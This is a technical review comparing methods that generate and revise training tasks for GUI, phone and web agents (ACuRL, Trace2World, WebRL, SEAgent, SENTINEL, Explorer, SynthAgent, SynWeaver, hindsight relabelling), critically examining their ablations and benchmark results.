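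The published examples don't show which description GPT-5 followed. The reply format requires GPT-5 to give the original task for each new task and explain what it changed, so every new task should have a recorded parent. But the examples in the paper are one task from each round for each program, without parents or success rates. For Impress, they are the slide-renaming task, a request for a three-item numbered list on slide 4, and a request to connect the top of a pyramid to some text on slide 5. Nothing suggests that any of these came from another.

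The evidence that the tasks became harder is also limited. Xue and colleagues report that the instructions grew longer from round to round and that the examples progress from single objects to combinations of several. But a longer instruction may just be more precise, and some examples don't fit the pattern. In Celestia, a program that simulates the night sky, the round 2 task is to set a date and time, turn on the light-travel delay and keep the simulation paused. The round 3 task is to show one grid and hide the others, which doesn't look any harder.

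Longer attempts would not show that the later tasks were harder either, because Xue and colleagues raised the step limit from 15 in round 1 to 20 in round 2 and 25 in round 3. An agent could take more steps in later rounds even if the tasks were no harder. A better test would be to give the untrained agent tasks from all three rounds, with the same step limit, and see whether its success rate falls.

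### What the loop achieved

The agents improved, however GPT-5 used the feedback. On 107 slide-editing tests, UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose from 31.1% to 34.2%, 38.8% and 40.7% after the three rounds, a gain of about ten tests. Its gains in the other five programs were uneven. Its score rose only from 6.5% to 9.0% in the spreadsheet program Calc, but from 35.5% to 57.8% in the email program Thunderbird, which has just 15 tests, so the gain is about three tests. Qwen3-VL-8B improved more in Calc, from 15.3% to 24.2%.

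To find out what caused the improvement, Xue and colleagues repeated the Impress training with parts of the loop removed. In one version, the generator wrote new tasks each round but received no feedback. In the other, the agent kept training on the tasks from round 1 for the same total number of steps.

| Training method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
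| New tasks without feedback | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| Round 1 tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

New tasks made more difference than feedback. The agent that kept its first set of tasks finished 8.1 points behind the full loop and got worse after round 1. Xue and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is plausible because the agent had trained on each task about 14 times by the end. If they are right, the success rates used to decide the next tasks are also in doubt, because an agent can get better at the tasks it practises while getting worse at others. The gap may also be partly due to less practice at the longer attempts that the tests allow, if this agent kept the 15-step limit of round 1.

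At the end, the agent with feedback scored 4.3 points higher than the agent without it, a difference of between four and five tests. The gap was already 4.4 points after the first round. From round 1 to round 3, the agent with feedback gained 6.5 points and the agent without it gained 6.6, so there is no sign that the later feedback made the agent improve faster. The useful feedback may therefore have been the results of round 0, from which GPT-5 could tell how weak the untrained agent was. Without that information, the first 75 steps of training left the agent slightly below its starting score of 31.1%, presumably because many of the tasks were at the wrong level.

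This is one comparison in one program, and the three runs behind each figure appear to repeat the tests rather than the training. Removing the feedback removed more than the success rates, since the generator then had no basis for writing harder tasks for one parent and preparatory ones for another. A more informative control would keep the prompt and shuffle the success rates among the tasks. If the agent improved just as much, the benefit would come from asking for a mixture of difficulties rather than from the results of individual tasks.

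When Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-5 as the task generator, it did almost as well, but the test lasted only one round. The agent's starting score of 27.0% suggests that it was also Qwen3-VL-8B. If so, the model wrote tasks to train another copy of itself, which is encouraging for developers who want to avoid a proprietary generator. But the only feedback came from round 0, so it's unclear whether a small model would respond sensibly as the agent improves.

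Xue and colleagues also compare ACuRL with three earlier methods that adjust their training as the agent learns. The strongest of these, *SEAgent*, scored 31.9% on Impress to ACuRL's 44.5%, and 15.2% on Celestia to ACuRL's 24.2%. The two tied at 43.5% on the word processor Writer, and *SEAgent* led by 29% to 28% on the mathematics program KAlgebra. The office scores in this comparison cover only the 47 Impress and 23 Writer tasks from OSWorld, while the main results also include tasks from a second benchmark, OfficeWorld, which is why ACuRL's Impress score is 40.7% elsewhere.

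On this smaller set, the lead is about six tests on Impress and about three on Celestia. ACuRL needed 225 steps of reinforcement learning, while *SEAgent* needed about 1,000 after an initial stage of imitation. ACuRL also learns from complete attempts with many steps, while *SEAgent* learns from one step at a time, so ACuRL's lead can't be credited to the way it chooses the next task.

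## Does feedback produce better training tasks than generation without it?

When Xue and colleagues removed the feedback from ACuRL, their agent's final score was 4.3 points lower, but they tested this in only one program. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2World*, ran a larger test on phone apps. They continued training one partly trained agent in several ways, including on tasks a language model wrote after seeing how the agent had done and, separately, on tasks the same model wrote without that information. The agent trained with feedback completed 61.1% of a 1,044-task benchmark, and the agent trained without it completed 56.9%.

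This is the best-controlled comparison so far, but the two versions differed in more than the information given to the generator. How much of the 4.2-point difference we can attribute to feedback depends on how the pipeline makes and filters its tasks.

### Tasks from a frozen model of each app

Real phone apps are awkward to train in because an agent practising a coffee order may make a real purchase, and the app is hard to return to its earlier state. The researchers therefore collected 1,570 recordings of people completing workflows in 50 Chinese apps and used language models to rebuild each app as a browser copy that software can reset.

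Before any code exists, a language model combines all the recordings of an app into one description of its pages, its data and the effect of each action. For example, if one recording starts from a home page for Xi'an and another from a home page for Beijing, the description treats these as the same page with a different city setting. If the same tap has different effects in two recordings and nothing on the screen explains why, the description leaves the effect unspecified, and the control does nothing in the copy of the app. The researchers then freeze the description. A separate check replays every recorded workflow in the copy, and a repair agent may correct the copy but not the description.

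Freezing the app's behavior matters because the agent's results influence later tasks. In the real Meituan, a delivery and local-services app, tapping the control that disables quick payment opens a confirmation box. One rival method that the researchers tested built a copy that switched the setting off at once. An agent trained in that copy would earn rewards for a shortcut that doesn't exist in the real app. In Trace2World, feedback can lead to new tasks and new data, but it can't change how an app behaves.

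The generator works from an index of each tested copy's pages, controls, item types, visible fields and working operations. The index also lists dependencies, such as a value on one page that should decide a choice on another. One recorded Meituan workflow took 13 actions to find a shop, choose a coffee and reach the checkout. From the same operations, the generator composed a 20-step task in which the agent had to compare shops by distance, go back to the nearest one, order two vouchers for a latte and check the amount before submitting. The latte was not in the recording, but it used the same page layout and purchase steps as the recorded coffee.

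The generator receives feedback as a summary of the agent's earlier attempts. To write it, a language model first sets aside failures that the software caused. It then groups the remaining attempts by skill and notes where the agent is weak, what it has mastered and how it tends to fail. For instance, the agent may repeat an action that has no effect or lose track of which item it chose. The language model is not allowed to look at benchmark results.

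The generator proposed 576 tasks in each of two rounds. The pipeline rejected 77 in the first round and 90 in the second because they needed behaviour that the app's description didn't support. After tests in the running copies, 426 and 427 remained. The agent in training and a stronger outside model, Qwen3.7-Plus, then each attempted every remaining task four times. If the outside model never succeeded, the pipeline held the task back. If the agent's average reward was above 0.8, the generator tried to make the task harder, at most twice. It never simplified a task that was too hard. Each round ended with 384 tasks.

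The outside solver was a fairly good filter. People could do 194 of the 200 accepted tasks they tried and 36 of the 400 rejected ones. The filter therefore discards some hard but valid tasks, which might have been useful later.

### Four ways to continue training

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. It completed 40.9% of the benchmark before training and 48.7% after one pass through 1,280 seed tasks based on the recordings. From that checkpoint, the researchers continued training in four ways, each for 20 more updates on two batches of 384 tasks. They ran each version with three random seeds. They also tested the agents on MobileGym, a 256-task benchmark from another team.

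| Tasks in the continued training | Main benchmark | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|
| None (the shared checkpoint) | 48.7% | 15.8% |
| More of the seed tasks | 52.2% | 19.7% |
| Seed tasks with different items or names | 55.3% | 21.0% |
| Newly composed tasks, no feedback | 56.9% | 22.2% |
| Newly composed tasks with feedback | 61.1% | 25.2% |

The agent gained 12.4 points over the checkpoint when the task generator used feedback and 8.2 points when it didn't, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't need feedback. New tasks also mattered more than feedback in the ACuRL results.

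Training longer on the seed tasks did not match the result of training with feedback. The researchers extended the seed-task version until it had learned from as many groups of attempts with varied rewards as the feedback version had. This took 47 updates instead of 20, and the agent reached only 54.3%. Some of the remaining difference may come from the step limit, which was 30 for the seed tasks and their renamed versions but 45 for newly composed tasks. The fairest comparison is between the two versions with newly composed tasks, because they had the same limit.

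Even for that pair, the main benchmark probably favours the agent with feedback. Of the 1,044 test tasks, 288 belong to the same family as the tasks written with feedback. Of these, 192 are workflows that the researchers kept out of training, and 96 are training tasks with the items replaced. The 4.2-point gap is about 44 tasks, and some of it could come from this similarity.

MobileGym is better evidence because its tasks have a separate origin. The gap there was 3.0 points, or about eight tasks. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across seeds, so the gap has a standard error of about 1.0. Feedback probably helped, but three seeds are too few to tell whether it added one point or five.

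The results on real phones are less encouraging. The researchers ran 100 tasks both in the copies and on actual devices. On the phones, training on the seed tasks alone raised the agent's completion rate by 15.7 points over the untrained model, and adding both feedback batches brought the gain to 16.3 points. The 0.6-point difference is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The phones themselves may not be the reason, since the gain on the same tasks in simulation also rose only from 16.7 to 18.7 points. Eighty of the tasks came from the recorded kind of workflow, and the seed tasks may already have taught most of what those eighty required. Still, these results give a developer who cares about everyday tasks on real phones little evidence that the feedback rounds were worth running.

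### Better proposals or better screening?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also measured how many tasks in each batch had a learning signal, which they defined as a standard deviation above 0.1 in the reward over four attempts. They gave partial credit, so a failed attempt that reached two of a task's five checkpoints earned 0.4. A task could therefore have a signal even if every attempt failed, as long as some attempts got further than others.

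With feedback, 76.8% of the tasks in the first round and 75.3% in the second had a signal, compared with 47.9% and 44.0% without it. Most of the difference came from the tasks the generator first proposed. In the first round, 66.0% of the feedback candidates already had a signal when they passed their tests in the running app, which accounts for about 18 of the 29 points. Making easy tasks harder raised the share to 71.6%, and dropping the remaining unsuitable tasks raised it to 76.8%. The difference in the second round divides in much the same way.

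Refinement could not have contributed much, because few tasks qualified for it. Of the 426 candidates in the first round, 60 were too easy. The generator made 29 of them usable with one refinement and another seven with two. Fifteen were still too easy after two refinements, and for the other nine the generator found no harder version that the app supported.

The generator also seems to have been finding this particular agent's weaknesses. Between the first and second feedback batches, the share of proposed tasks that required the agent to carry information between pages, return to something later or recover from a problem rose from 46% to 71%. The agent's pass rate on the candidates fell from 41% to 29%, even though it had trained in between, while the outside solver's fell only from 71% to 66%. If the tasks had simply become harder in general, the solver's pass rate should have fallen more.

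A batch with more learning signal doesn't necessarily produce a better agent, though. In another run, the researchers trained on all 426 and 427 candidates without screening them by the agent's results. That agent scored 57.8%, 0.9 points above the one without feedback and 3.3 below the one with the full procedure. These scores suggest that most of the benchmark gain came from screening and refinement and little from better proposals, but the true split could be quite different. Scores vary by about a point between seeds, and screening removed only about a tenth of the candidates, so it's hard to see how it could add three points.

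The version without feedback can't settle whether feedback produces better tasks, because it lacked three things. The generator had no summary of the agent's weaknesses, tasks didn't become harder after the agent mastered them, and the agent's own attempts weren't used to screen tasks for the batch. The researchers instead drew tasks at random from those the outside solver could do. A more informative control would keep the screening and remove only the summary.

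Such a control might do well if it could generate enough tasks. Suppose a developer wants 384 tasks that all have a learning signal. Without feedback, about 46% of working candidates have one, so the developer would need about 835 of them. The rate for the feedback generator's unrefined candidates is 65%, which reduces the number needed to about 590. Feedback would then save roughly 30% of the work of writing, testing and trying out tasks. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't mean feedback produces tasks that no other method could.

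### Other ways to use the agent's results

Several other systems feed results back to the generator in different forms. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early example for web agents, bases new tasks on instructions that the agent failed. *SEAgent* keeps a written guidebook to the software and adds information from the agent's attempts. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents that call software functions instead of using a screen. It writes a different kind of task depending on whether all, some or none of the attempts succeeded.

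| System | Feedback to the generator | What changes in the task | Filter on new tasks | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace2World | Summary of weak and mastered skills | Instruction, starting data and check | Supported behaviour, tests in the app, outside solver, agent's attempts | Same generator without feedback |
| WebRL | Failed instructions | Instruction | Predicted success rate, then a feasibility check by GPT-4o | First phase's instructions throughout |
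| SEAgent | Successes, failures and descriptions of screen changes | Instruction | Only the rules in the generator's prompt | Other ways of generating tasks |
| SENTINEL | Outcomes and an analysis of the attempts | User's request, records and check | Trial run of the correct actions, then a model's review | Reinforcement learning on fixed tasks |

As the last column shows, only Trace2World has a version in which the same generator writes new tasks without the agent's results. The other comparisons can show whether a method works as a whole, but they can't isolate the effect of feedback.

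In **WebRL**, the agent practised on copies of several websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map. Before each of the eight training phases, a language model wrote new instructions modelled on earlier failures. The critic, a part of the training method that estimates the chance of success, then scored each instruction from its starting page, and the pipeline kept those with scores between 0.05 and 0.75. This scoring requires no trial attempts, but it relies on the critic's estimates for instructions that the agent has never tried. GPT-4o then removed impossible tasks, using a prompt that the researchers had written after reviewing generated tasks by hand.

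One instruction from the first phase was to find the order quantity in a report on best-selling products in October 2022, "for the year", but it's unclear how a report on one month can be for a year. An instruction from the second phase was to find the same field for January 2022, "with a yearly interval", which makes it clearer that the year is a setting of the report. Qi and colleagues argue that success on the clear version helps the agent with the unclear one. Other new instructions were more complex than the failed ones. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method as making failed instructions either simpler or more complicated. Rewriting can therefore make tasks easier or harder, and the critic's filter mostly sets the difficulty.

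An eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved 20.6% of 165 web tasks after imitation learning and 42.4% after further training on new tasks written from its failures. When the agent kept training on the first phase's instructions, it improved more slowly and levelled off lower. Like the similar ACuRL experiment, this shows that an agent benefits from new tasks. It doesn't show that those tasks had to come from failures, since the researchers didn't compare them with new instructions written from successes or without using earlier attempts.

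SEAgent's feedback includes facts about the software as well as the agent's results. In the earlier rectangle example, adding the shape opened a panel with settings for fill, line, colour and transparency. A judge model described this change, and the generator added the settings to its guidebook. The generator could reliably ask for a rectangle with 50% transparency only after that. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning what the program can do. Exploring the program for just as long might teach the generator much of this without any record of success or failure.

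The generator's prompt also asks for tasks that work on concepts the agent struggled with and break down its earlier errors, so the method doesn't build only on successes. The generated tasks must have been far easier than the benchmark tests, even allowing for a lenient judge. Before training, the agent passed 11.3% of the tests in five programs, but by the published counts of successes and failures, the judge passed 70% of the agent's attempts at the first generated tasks in those programs. The share was 76% and 77% in the next two phases and 66% in the last, so the tasks' difficulty seems to have grown faster than the agent's ability only in the last phase.

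The researchers trained agents on tasks from three methods and tested them in the code editor VS Code and the night-sky program Celestia. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the tasks, the guidebook method scored 37.7% in VS Code and 9.1% in Celestia, while an adapted version of the WebRL method scored 27.5% and 0%. In VS Code, the choice of language model mattered almost as much as the choice of method, since switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the WebRL method's score to 36.2%. With Gemini, NNetNav, which writes instructions to fit what an agent has already done, scored slightly higher than the guidebook method in VS Code (43.6% to 42.3%) but lower in Celestia (5.1% to 12.1%).

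A guidebook may well be more useful for unfamiliar software, as the researchers suggest, but the differences in Celestia amount to two or three tests. The WebRL method was also designed for websites, so adapting it may have made it less effective. None of these runs tested the guidebook method without feedback.

**SENTINEL** simplifies a task after two full groups of attempts without a success. A language model uses the failed attempts to work out where the agent goes wrong and which rule it is breaking, and the generator then writes an easier task that covers only that part. In contrast, Trace2World never simplifies a task, and the ACuRL prompt responds to failure by moving the agent to a new scenario.

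In one banking task, a customer asks to unlock a debit card after entering the wrong PIN too often. The agent must refuse, close the card and order a replacement. It fails because it wrongly tells the customer that express delivery and a premium card design are free. In the easier version, the customer asks only for a replacement card, so the agent can practise the part about fees. Once the agent masters this version, the generator gradually makes it harder again until it is closer to the original task, a step the ACuRL prompt does not include.

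When the agent succeeds, the generator writes a harder task that tests the same rule but makes breaking it more tempting. Suppose the agent has learned to work out a savings rate from a customer's bonuses. In the harder task, the balance is below the $10,000 needed for the higher rate for half of the month, but the customer insists on the full rate. If only some attempts succeed, a language model groups the failures by type, and the generator writes new situations in which the same mistakes could occur. The generator also writes some tasks for rules that no training task has covered yet.

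The system uses a second kind of feedback to decide how many tasks of each kind to write. A generated task is a hit if a group of attempts at it later has mixed outcomes. It is a miss if every attempt in a group succeeds, or if two groups pass without a mix. For each kind of task k, with h hits and m misses among its recent tasks, the hit rate and the chance that the next task is of that kind are

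r_k = (h + α) / (h + m + 2α)

P(k) = (1 − ε) · r_k / (sum of all the hit rates) + ε / K

K is the number of kinds available. The constant α keeps the hit rate near one half for kinds with few results, and ε ensures that the generator keeps trying every kind. Suppose α = 1, ε = 0.2 and there are four kinds with eight recent tasks each. If easier variants have six hits, harder variants have one, and the other two kinds have four each, the hit rates are 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The next task has about a 34% chance of being an easier variant and about a 13% chance of being a harder one. If the agent improves and the easier variants stop producing mixed results, their share falls without anyone setting a new threshold.

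Every new task needs a new check, because the correct outcome depends on the new customer's records. The generator first finds the relevant rules in the bank's documents and quotes them. It then writes the records, the customer's behaviour and the correct sequence of function calls, and runs those calls to make sure they work. A separate model reviews the result and rejects the task if more than one outcome would be correct. The expected outcome comes from the written rules rather than from what a model did. This method would be harder to apply to most desktop software, which has no written rules for what a finished slide should look like.

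Wang, Lu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary group-based reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks. In banking, their method scored 5.0 points higher with a 27-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter one. It also scored 3.3 points higher in retail and 5.0 points higher in airline bookings. The larger model's banking score rose from 25.0% to 60.8% overall, but that rise includes an earlier stage of supervised training, and ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for much of the rest.

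The gains here are about as large as those from feedback in ACuRL and Trace2World, but they also include the benefit of having new tasks at all. If new tasks alone help as much as they did in those two systems, feedback's contribution could be quite small. However, the larger model gained more than the smaller one in banking, which is some reason to doubt that feedback only helps weak agents, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

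## What happens when the task changes during an attempt?

The previous section covered rewriting between attempts. A pipeline that rewrites a task during an attempt usually aims instead to produce an instruction and a trajectory that match, so that another model can learn by imitating the recorded actions. If the website lacks something the task mentions, changing the task may save an attempt that would otherwise be useless.

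Explorer and SynthAgent, two systems for web agents, both revise tasks during an attempt. Explorer starts with a vague task and revises it after every action, while SynthAgent starts with a specific one and revises it only when the task conflicts with the website. SynthAgent's developers compared the two and found their own data far more useful for training, but they ran Explorer on websites it wasn't designed for.

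### A task that takes shape along the way

Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Explorer*, wanted training data from as many websites as possible. They argue that a model that proposes tasks from a homepage, or from memory, overlooks the richer content of the deeper pages. They therefore let the task develop as the agent moves through the site, with GPT-4o in four roles:

1. The proposer sees the homepage, suggests a task and takes the first action.
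2. The refiner chooses each further action and then updates the task to fit all the actions so far. It stops when the actions add up to a complete task.
3. The summarizer reads the whole record and writes a final description, which should state the goal without the steps.
4. The verifier judges whether the trajectory achieves that goal.

In one example, the task begins as "Find today's deals on Amazon" and ends as a request to check out with a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off. No model could have written the second version from the homepage, because it depends on that day's discounts. The agent has already found the router and the discount, so both exist.

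The refiner picks its next action before it updates the task, so the agent's actions shape the task at least as much as the task shapes them. The resulting trajectories are sometimes aimless. In one that the verifier rejected, the agent looked at various products in a shop but never put one in the cart. The verifier accepted about 94,000 of 175,000 trajectories, and the accepted ones averaged 7.7 steps and cost about $0.28 each.

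Pahuja and colleagues trained two small models on about 30,000 trajectories and tested them on Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark that uses real websites. On the 83 tasks that they could reliably reach, Phi-3.5V rose from 2.4% to 18.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B from 14.5% to 19.3%, taking the best of three runs. Qwen2-VL-7B's gain was only four tasks. It improved more clearly on MiniWob++, a set of short single-page tasks, from 37.0% to 53.3%.

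The data was evidently useful, but these experiments don't show that the continuous rewriting helped. The researchers varied the amount of data and the model they trained, but they didn't compare their tasks with ones that stayed fixed during the attempt. The benefit could have come mainly from the 49,000 different web addresses in the data.

They also looked at 20 of the trained agents' failures on Mind2Web-Live. The most common problem was that the agent did things unrelated to its task. This could come from training on records whose early actions served some other purpose, but 20 failures is a very small sample, and an untrained model might well make the same mistake.

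### Rewriting only after a conflict

SynthAgent is the system that Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built around the exploration by function described earlier. They revised their paper in 2026 under the title *SynthAgent*. Because each task comes from a single action, it is specific from the start but may not fit the site. The pipeline rewrites it during the attempt if any of three conditions holds:

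- The task refers to something that doesn't exist or that contradicts what the agent sees.
- The task lacks a detail that the agent needs and can't work out from the attempt so far, such as a username for logging in.
- The agent has stalled, which means that three actions in a row changed nothing or that it went through the same loop of pages or errors twice.

A language model then writes a replacement task according to four principles. The new task should fill in missing details, match what the website shows, be simpler if the agent is blocked, and stay in a similar category. It should also stay as close as possible to the original intent. The agent continues from the page it has reached.

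Suppose the task is "Use the waterproof filter to find the cheapest hiking jacket in size M." The agent opens the jacket page, selects size M, scrolls through the filters and opens a menu called "Features". The shop turns out to have no waterproof filter, so the first condition holds. Two replacements would both fit the shop:

- "Find the cheapest hiking jacket in size M." The agent can finish this by sorting the jackets by price.
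- "Find the cheapest hiking jacket in size M that is described as waterproof." The agent has to open product pages and read them.

The longer task is closer to what a customer would want, while the shorter one follows the principle of simplifying when blocked. The four principles don't settle which matters more, so the choice is up to the model.

Explorer might start the same visit with "Browse outdoor clothing", then narrow the task to hiking jackets, to size M, and finally to whichever jacket the agent opened. The missing filter would cause no conflict because no version of the task had required it.

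A published SynthAgent rewrite departs further from the original task than either jacket task does. The agent originally had to find the cheapest product in the search results for vitamin supplements, but the site didn't take it to the expected subcategory. The new task was to find the cheapest product in "Health & Household". Both tasks involve comparing prices in a shop, so their category is similar, but the answer to the new one might not be a vitamin supplement.

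Stalling is an unreliable sign that the task is flawed. If the shop does have a waterproof filter but only shows it after the agent presses a "More filters" button, an agent that never presses the button will stall too. Rewriting the task would then remove the step the agent needed to learn.

### Actions left over from an earlier version

When the task changes during an attempt, the actions already recorded stay the same. Wang, Liang and colleagues turn every step into a separate training example, in which the model receives the final version of the task and the recent history and learns to produce the recorded action. If the final task is to find the cheapest jacket in size M but the record still shows the agent opening the "Features" menu, the model learns to open that menu when asked for a cheap jacket.

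SynthAgent therefore cleans up the trajectory after the attempt. A language model reads the final task and the complete record, and it can remove steps, swap two steps whose order doesn't matter, drop the whole trajectory or keep it unchanged. In the jacket example, it should remove the visit to the "Features" menu. It might also swap the steps that select the size and sort by price.

The pipeline never runs the edited sequence on the website, so an edit could produce a sequence that wouldn't work. The model therefore reorders steps only when they are clearly independent. It left 58.6% of the trajectories unchanged, removed steps from 39.3%, reordered steps in 1.7% and dropped 0.4%.

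In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest product in the Electronics category by sorting the results by price. The sort control didn't work, and the agent repeated itself for 19 steps. The cleaned version has nine steps and ends with the agent scrolling through the products to find the cheapest. This is a much better demonstration, but the instruction still includes sorting by price, which the agent never managed to do.

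The cleaning prompt also lets the model change how a trajectory ends. If the model judges that success was achievable, it may replace the agent's action for giving up with the action for reporting completion. An abandoned attempt can thus become a demonstration of success without any further action on the website.

### How the two policies compared

To compare the policies, Wang, Liang and colleagues reimplemented Explorer and ran both systems with GPT-4.1 on WebArena's websites. This benchmark has local copies of five kinds of site: a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, a software project platform and a map.

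| Measure | Explorer, reimplemented | SynthAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Task changes per attempt | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Average steps in the record | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| Attempts over the step limit | 68.3% | 6.3% in the text, 0.0% in a table |
| Attempts judged complete | 30.5% | 96.5% |
| Task quality, out of 100 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Trajectory quality, out of 100 | 48.1 | 92.5 |
| Cost per trajectory | $0.22 | $0.13 |

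The paper gives two figures for SynthAgent's overruns, 0.0% and 6.3%, without explaining why they differ. The same table lists 9.2% for the version without trajectory cleaning, so the 0.0% presumably describes records that the cleaning had already shortened. The 6.3% matches neither the cleaned nor the uncleaned figure. Explorer's records had no such cleaning, so 9.2% is the fairest figure to compare with its 68.3%.

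The completion rates need the same correction. The judge passed 73.8% of SynthAgent's attempts before cleaning and 96.5% afterwards, although the agent had done nothing more on the websites. Few trajectories were dropped, so their removal can explain very little of the increase. Most of it must come from the judge grading shorter records, some with new endings. Even before cleaning, SynthAgent's rate was far above Explorer's 30.5%.

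Explorer's own figures aren't quite consistent either. The paper gives a limit of 30 steps, but if 68.3% of the attempts had used all 30, they alone would bring the average to 20.5, leaving no steps for the others. Either Explorer had a lower limit or the two figures are based on different ways of counting steps.

The quality scores came from GPT-4.1, which had also written the tasks, carried them out and cleaned the records. A different judge, Qwen3-30B, gave SynthAgent's trajectories a lower score than GPT-4.1 had, 75.0, but still rated them well above Explorer's, at 45.9. It rated Explorer's tasks slightly higher than SynthAgent's, at 73.0 to 71.8. Continuous rewriting therefore seems to produce good tasks but records that demonstrate them poorly.

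Training on SynthAgent's data also produced better results than training on Explorer's. Wang, Liang and colleagues trained two models on each set of data and tested them on 226 WebArena tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.8% before training, 4.4% after training on Explorer's data and 20.8% after training on SynthAgent's. UI-TARS scored 8.8%, 5.0% and 17.3%, in the same order.

It's less certain that Explorer's data made the models worse. Qwen's starting score includes 5.5% on the map site, which is impossible with the test's 32 map tasks, so the researchers probably measured that score on a larger set. Three of the five site scores for UI-TARS after training on Explorer's data are also impossible given the test's task counts. But these discrepancies can't explain the gap between the two trained Qwen models, which solved about 10 and 47 tasks.

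### Was the test fair to Explorer?

Pahuja and colleagues built Explorer to collect a few trajectories from each of many public websites, and they told it to stop whenever a site asked for a login. WebArena tasks often require an account, so Wang, Liang and colleagues had to add login support. They also had only five sites. A pipeline that starts every task from the homepage will probably repeat itself when generating hundreds of tasks for one site, and GPT-4.1 did rate the variety of Explorer's tasks at 54 out of 100, compared with 95 for SynthAgent's.

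The treatment of failed attempts may matter more. Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the poor training result largely to the attempts that ran out of steps. This suggests they either trained on those attempts or discarded them and had much less data left. In the original pipeline, the verifier would have rejected unfinished attempts, and the researchers could collect more.

Wang, Liang and colleagues inspected the trajectories and concluded that the overruns come from Explorer's design, not from a mistake in their version. This is plausible because a refiner that can add a new requirement after every action may never finish its task. However, the original Explorer used the same design and more than half of its trajectories passed the verifier, so the choice of websites and model must also matter. The comparison is good evidence for waiting for a conflict before changing the task when adapting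 an agent to a few known sites, but much weaker evidence for doing so when collecting data across thousands of sites.

### How much did the rewriting contribute?

SynthAgent differs from Explorer in more than its timing, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the rewriting. Wang, Liang and colleagues also built their system one part at a time and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the data from each version.

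| Version of SynthAgent | WebArena success |
|---|---|
| Tasks from basic exploration | 13.3% |
| With exploration by function | 15.9% |
| With task rewriting as well | 16.8% |
| With trajectory cleaning as well | 20.8% |

Adding task rewriting gained two tasks out of 226, which could easily be chance. Adding a step that cleans stray actions out of the record gained another nine. The researchers conclude that rewriting makes tasks feasible but leaves stray actions in the record, so its benefit appears only once these are removed.

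The results could be due almost entirely to cleaning the records. Agents wander and repeat themselves even when the task never changes, so cleaning records of unrewritten tasks could have helped just as much. Training an agent on those cleaned records would settle this, but the paper reports no benchmark score for such an agent.

Some indirect evidence supports the rewriting. Without it, only 47.4% of attempts were judged complete, so about half of the data showed an agent failing. But rewriting would raise the completion rate partly by design, because one of its four principles is to simplify the task when the agent is blocked.

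### Editing the task and the record together

In *SynWeaver*, a separate team, Wang, Hao and Yang (2026), later trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on SynthAgent's published data. They first trained it on information about the pages of the five WebArena sites, which raised its score on the same number of tasks from 12.0% to 14.2%. Training on 1,000 of SynthAgent's trajectories then raised the score to 16.8%, and training on the full release raised it to 18.6%. SynthAgent's data helped again, but by at most 4.4 points, compared with 12.0 and 8.4 in the original experiments. The gain may be smaller partly because this model had already been trained on information about the sites. The team didn't test Explorer.

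Wang, Hao and Yang object to changing the task before cleaning the record. They argue that the task then tends to follow whatever the agent has already done, until it "reads like" a procedure rather than a request. For example, a rewriter that must account for the visit to the "Features" menu might change the task to checking the available features and then finding the cheapest jacket.

Their own system, SynWeaver, has similar triggers, but when one fires, a stronger model can edit the task and the earlier steps together. If the earlier steps are still useful, the model changes only the task, so that the agent can finish in two or three more steps. If keeping them would leave too much noise, the model also deletes or reorders steps and revises the reasoning the agent recorded with them. It could therefore remove the visit to the "Features" menu and just ask for the cheapest jacket.

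The team compared joint editing with separate editing on the same starting tasks. Joint editing raised the share of successful tasks only from 71.9% to 74.8%, but 99.5% of its trajectories passed the final checks, compared with 90.6% for separate editing. After training, the agent scored 19.9% with joint editing and 15.0% with separate editing, a difference of 11 tasks. That gap probably overstates the advantage over SynthAgent, because training on SynthAgent's own data had produced a score of 16.8% in the same set-up.

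Joint editing makes the record less accurate, because the revised reasoning explains early actions by a goal the agent didn't have when it took them. The preference for tasks two or three steps from completion also favours goals the agent has nearly reached, so in the jacket example, the model would probably drop the word "waterproof" rather than have the agent read a page of product descriptions.

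## What is gained and lost by rewriting the task to match what the agent did?

Relabelling replaces the instruction after an attempt with one that the recorded actions fulfilled. This can turn a failed attempt into a correct demonstration with a few calls to a language model. But the new instruction leaves out whatever the agent couldn't do, so relabelled data mostly shows what the agent can already do. Agents trained on relabelled data have still improved at their original tasks, and the evidence is strongest when they also kept training on those tasks.

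### From positions to sentences

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so an agent can learn from it how to reach that spot. The method stores each step of an attempt with its original goal and again with one or more goals that the attempt did reach. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do.

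In one test, an agent had to flip a row of switches into a given pattern and got no credit until every switch was right. Ordinary learning worked for at most 13 switches, while learning with relabelling worked for 50. With relabelling, a simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects to a target almost perfectly. The same algorithm failed at all three tasks without relabelling.

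The method needs a test f_g(s), which equals 1 when state s satisfies goal g, and a rule m that finds a satisfied goal for any state:

f_m(s)(s) = 1

When a robot moves an object on a table, the relabeling rule sets the goal to the object's final position. This label is always correct, and one position is as sensible a goal as another.

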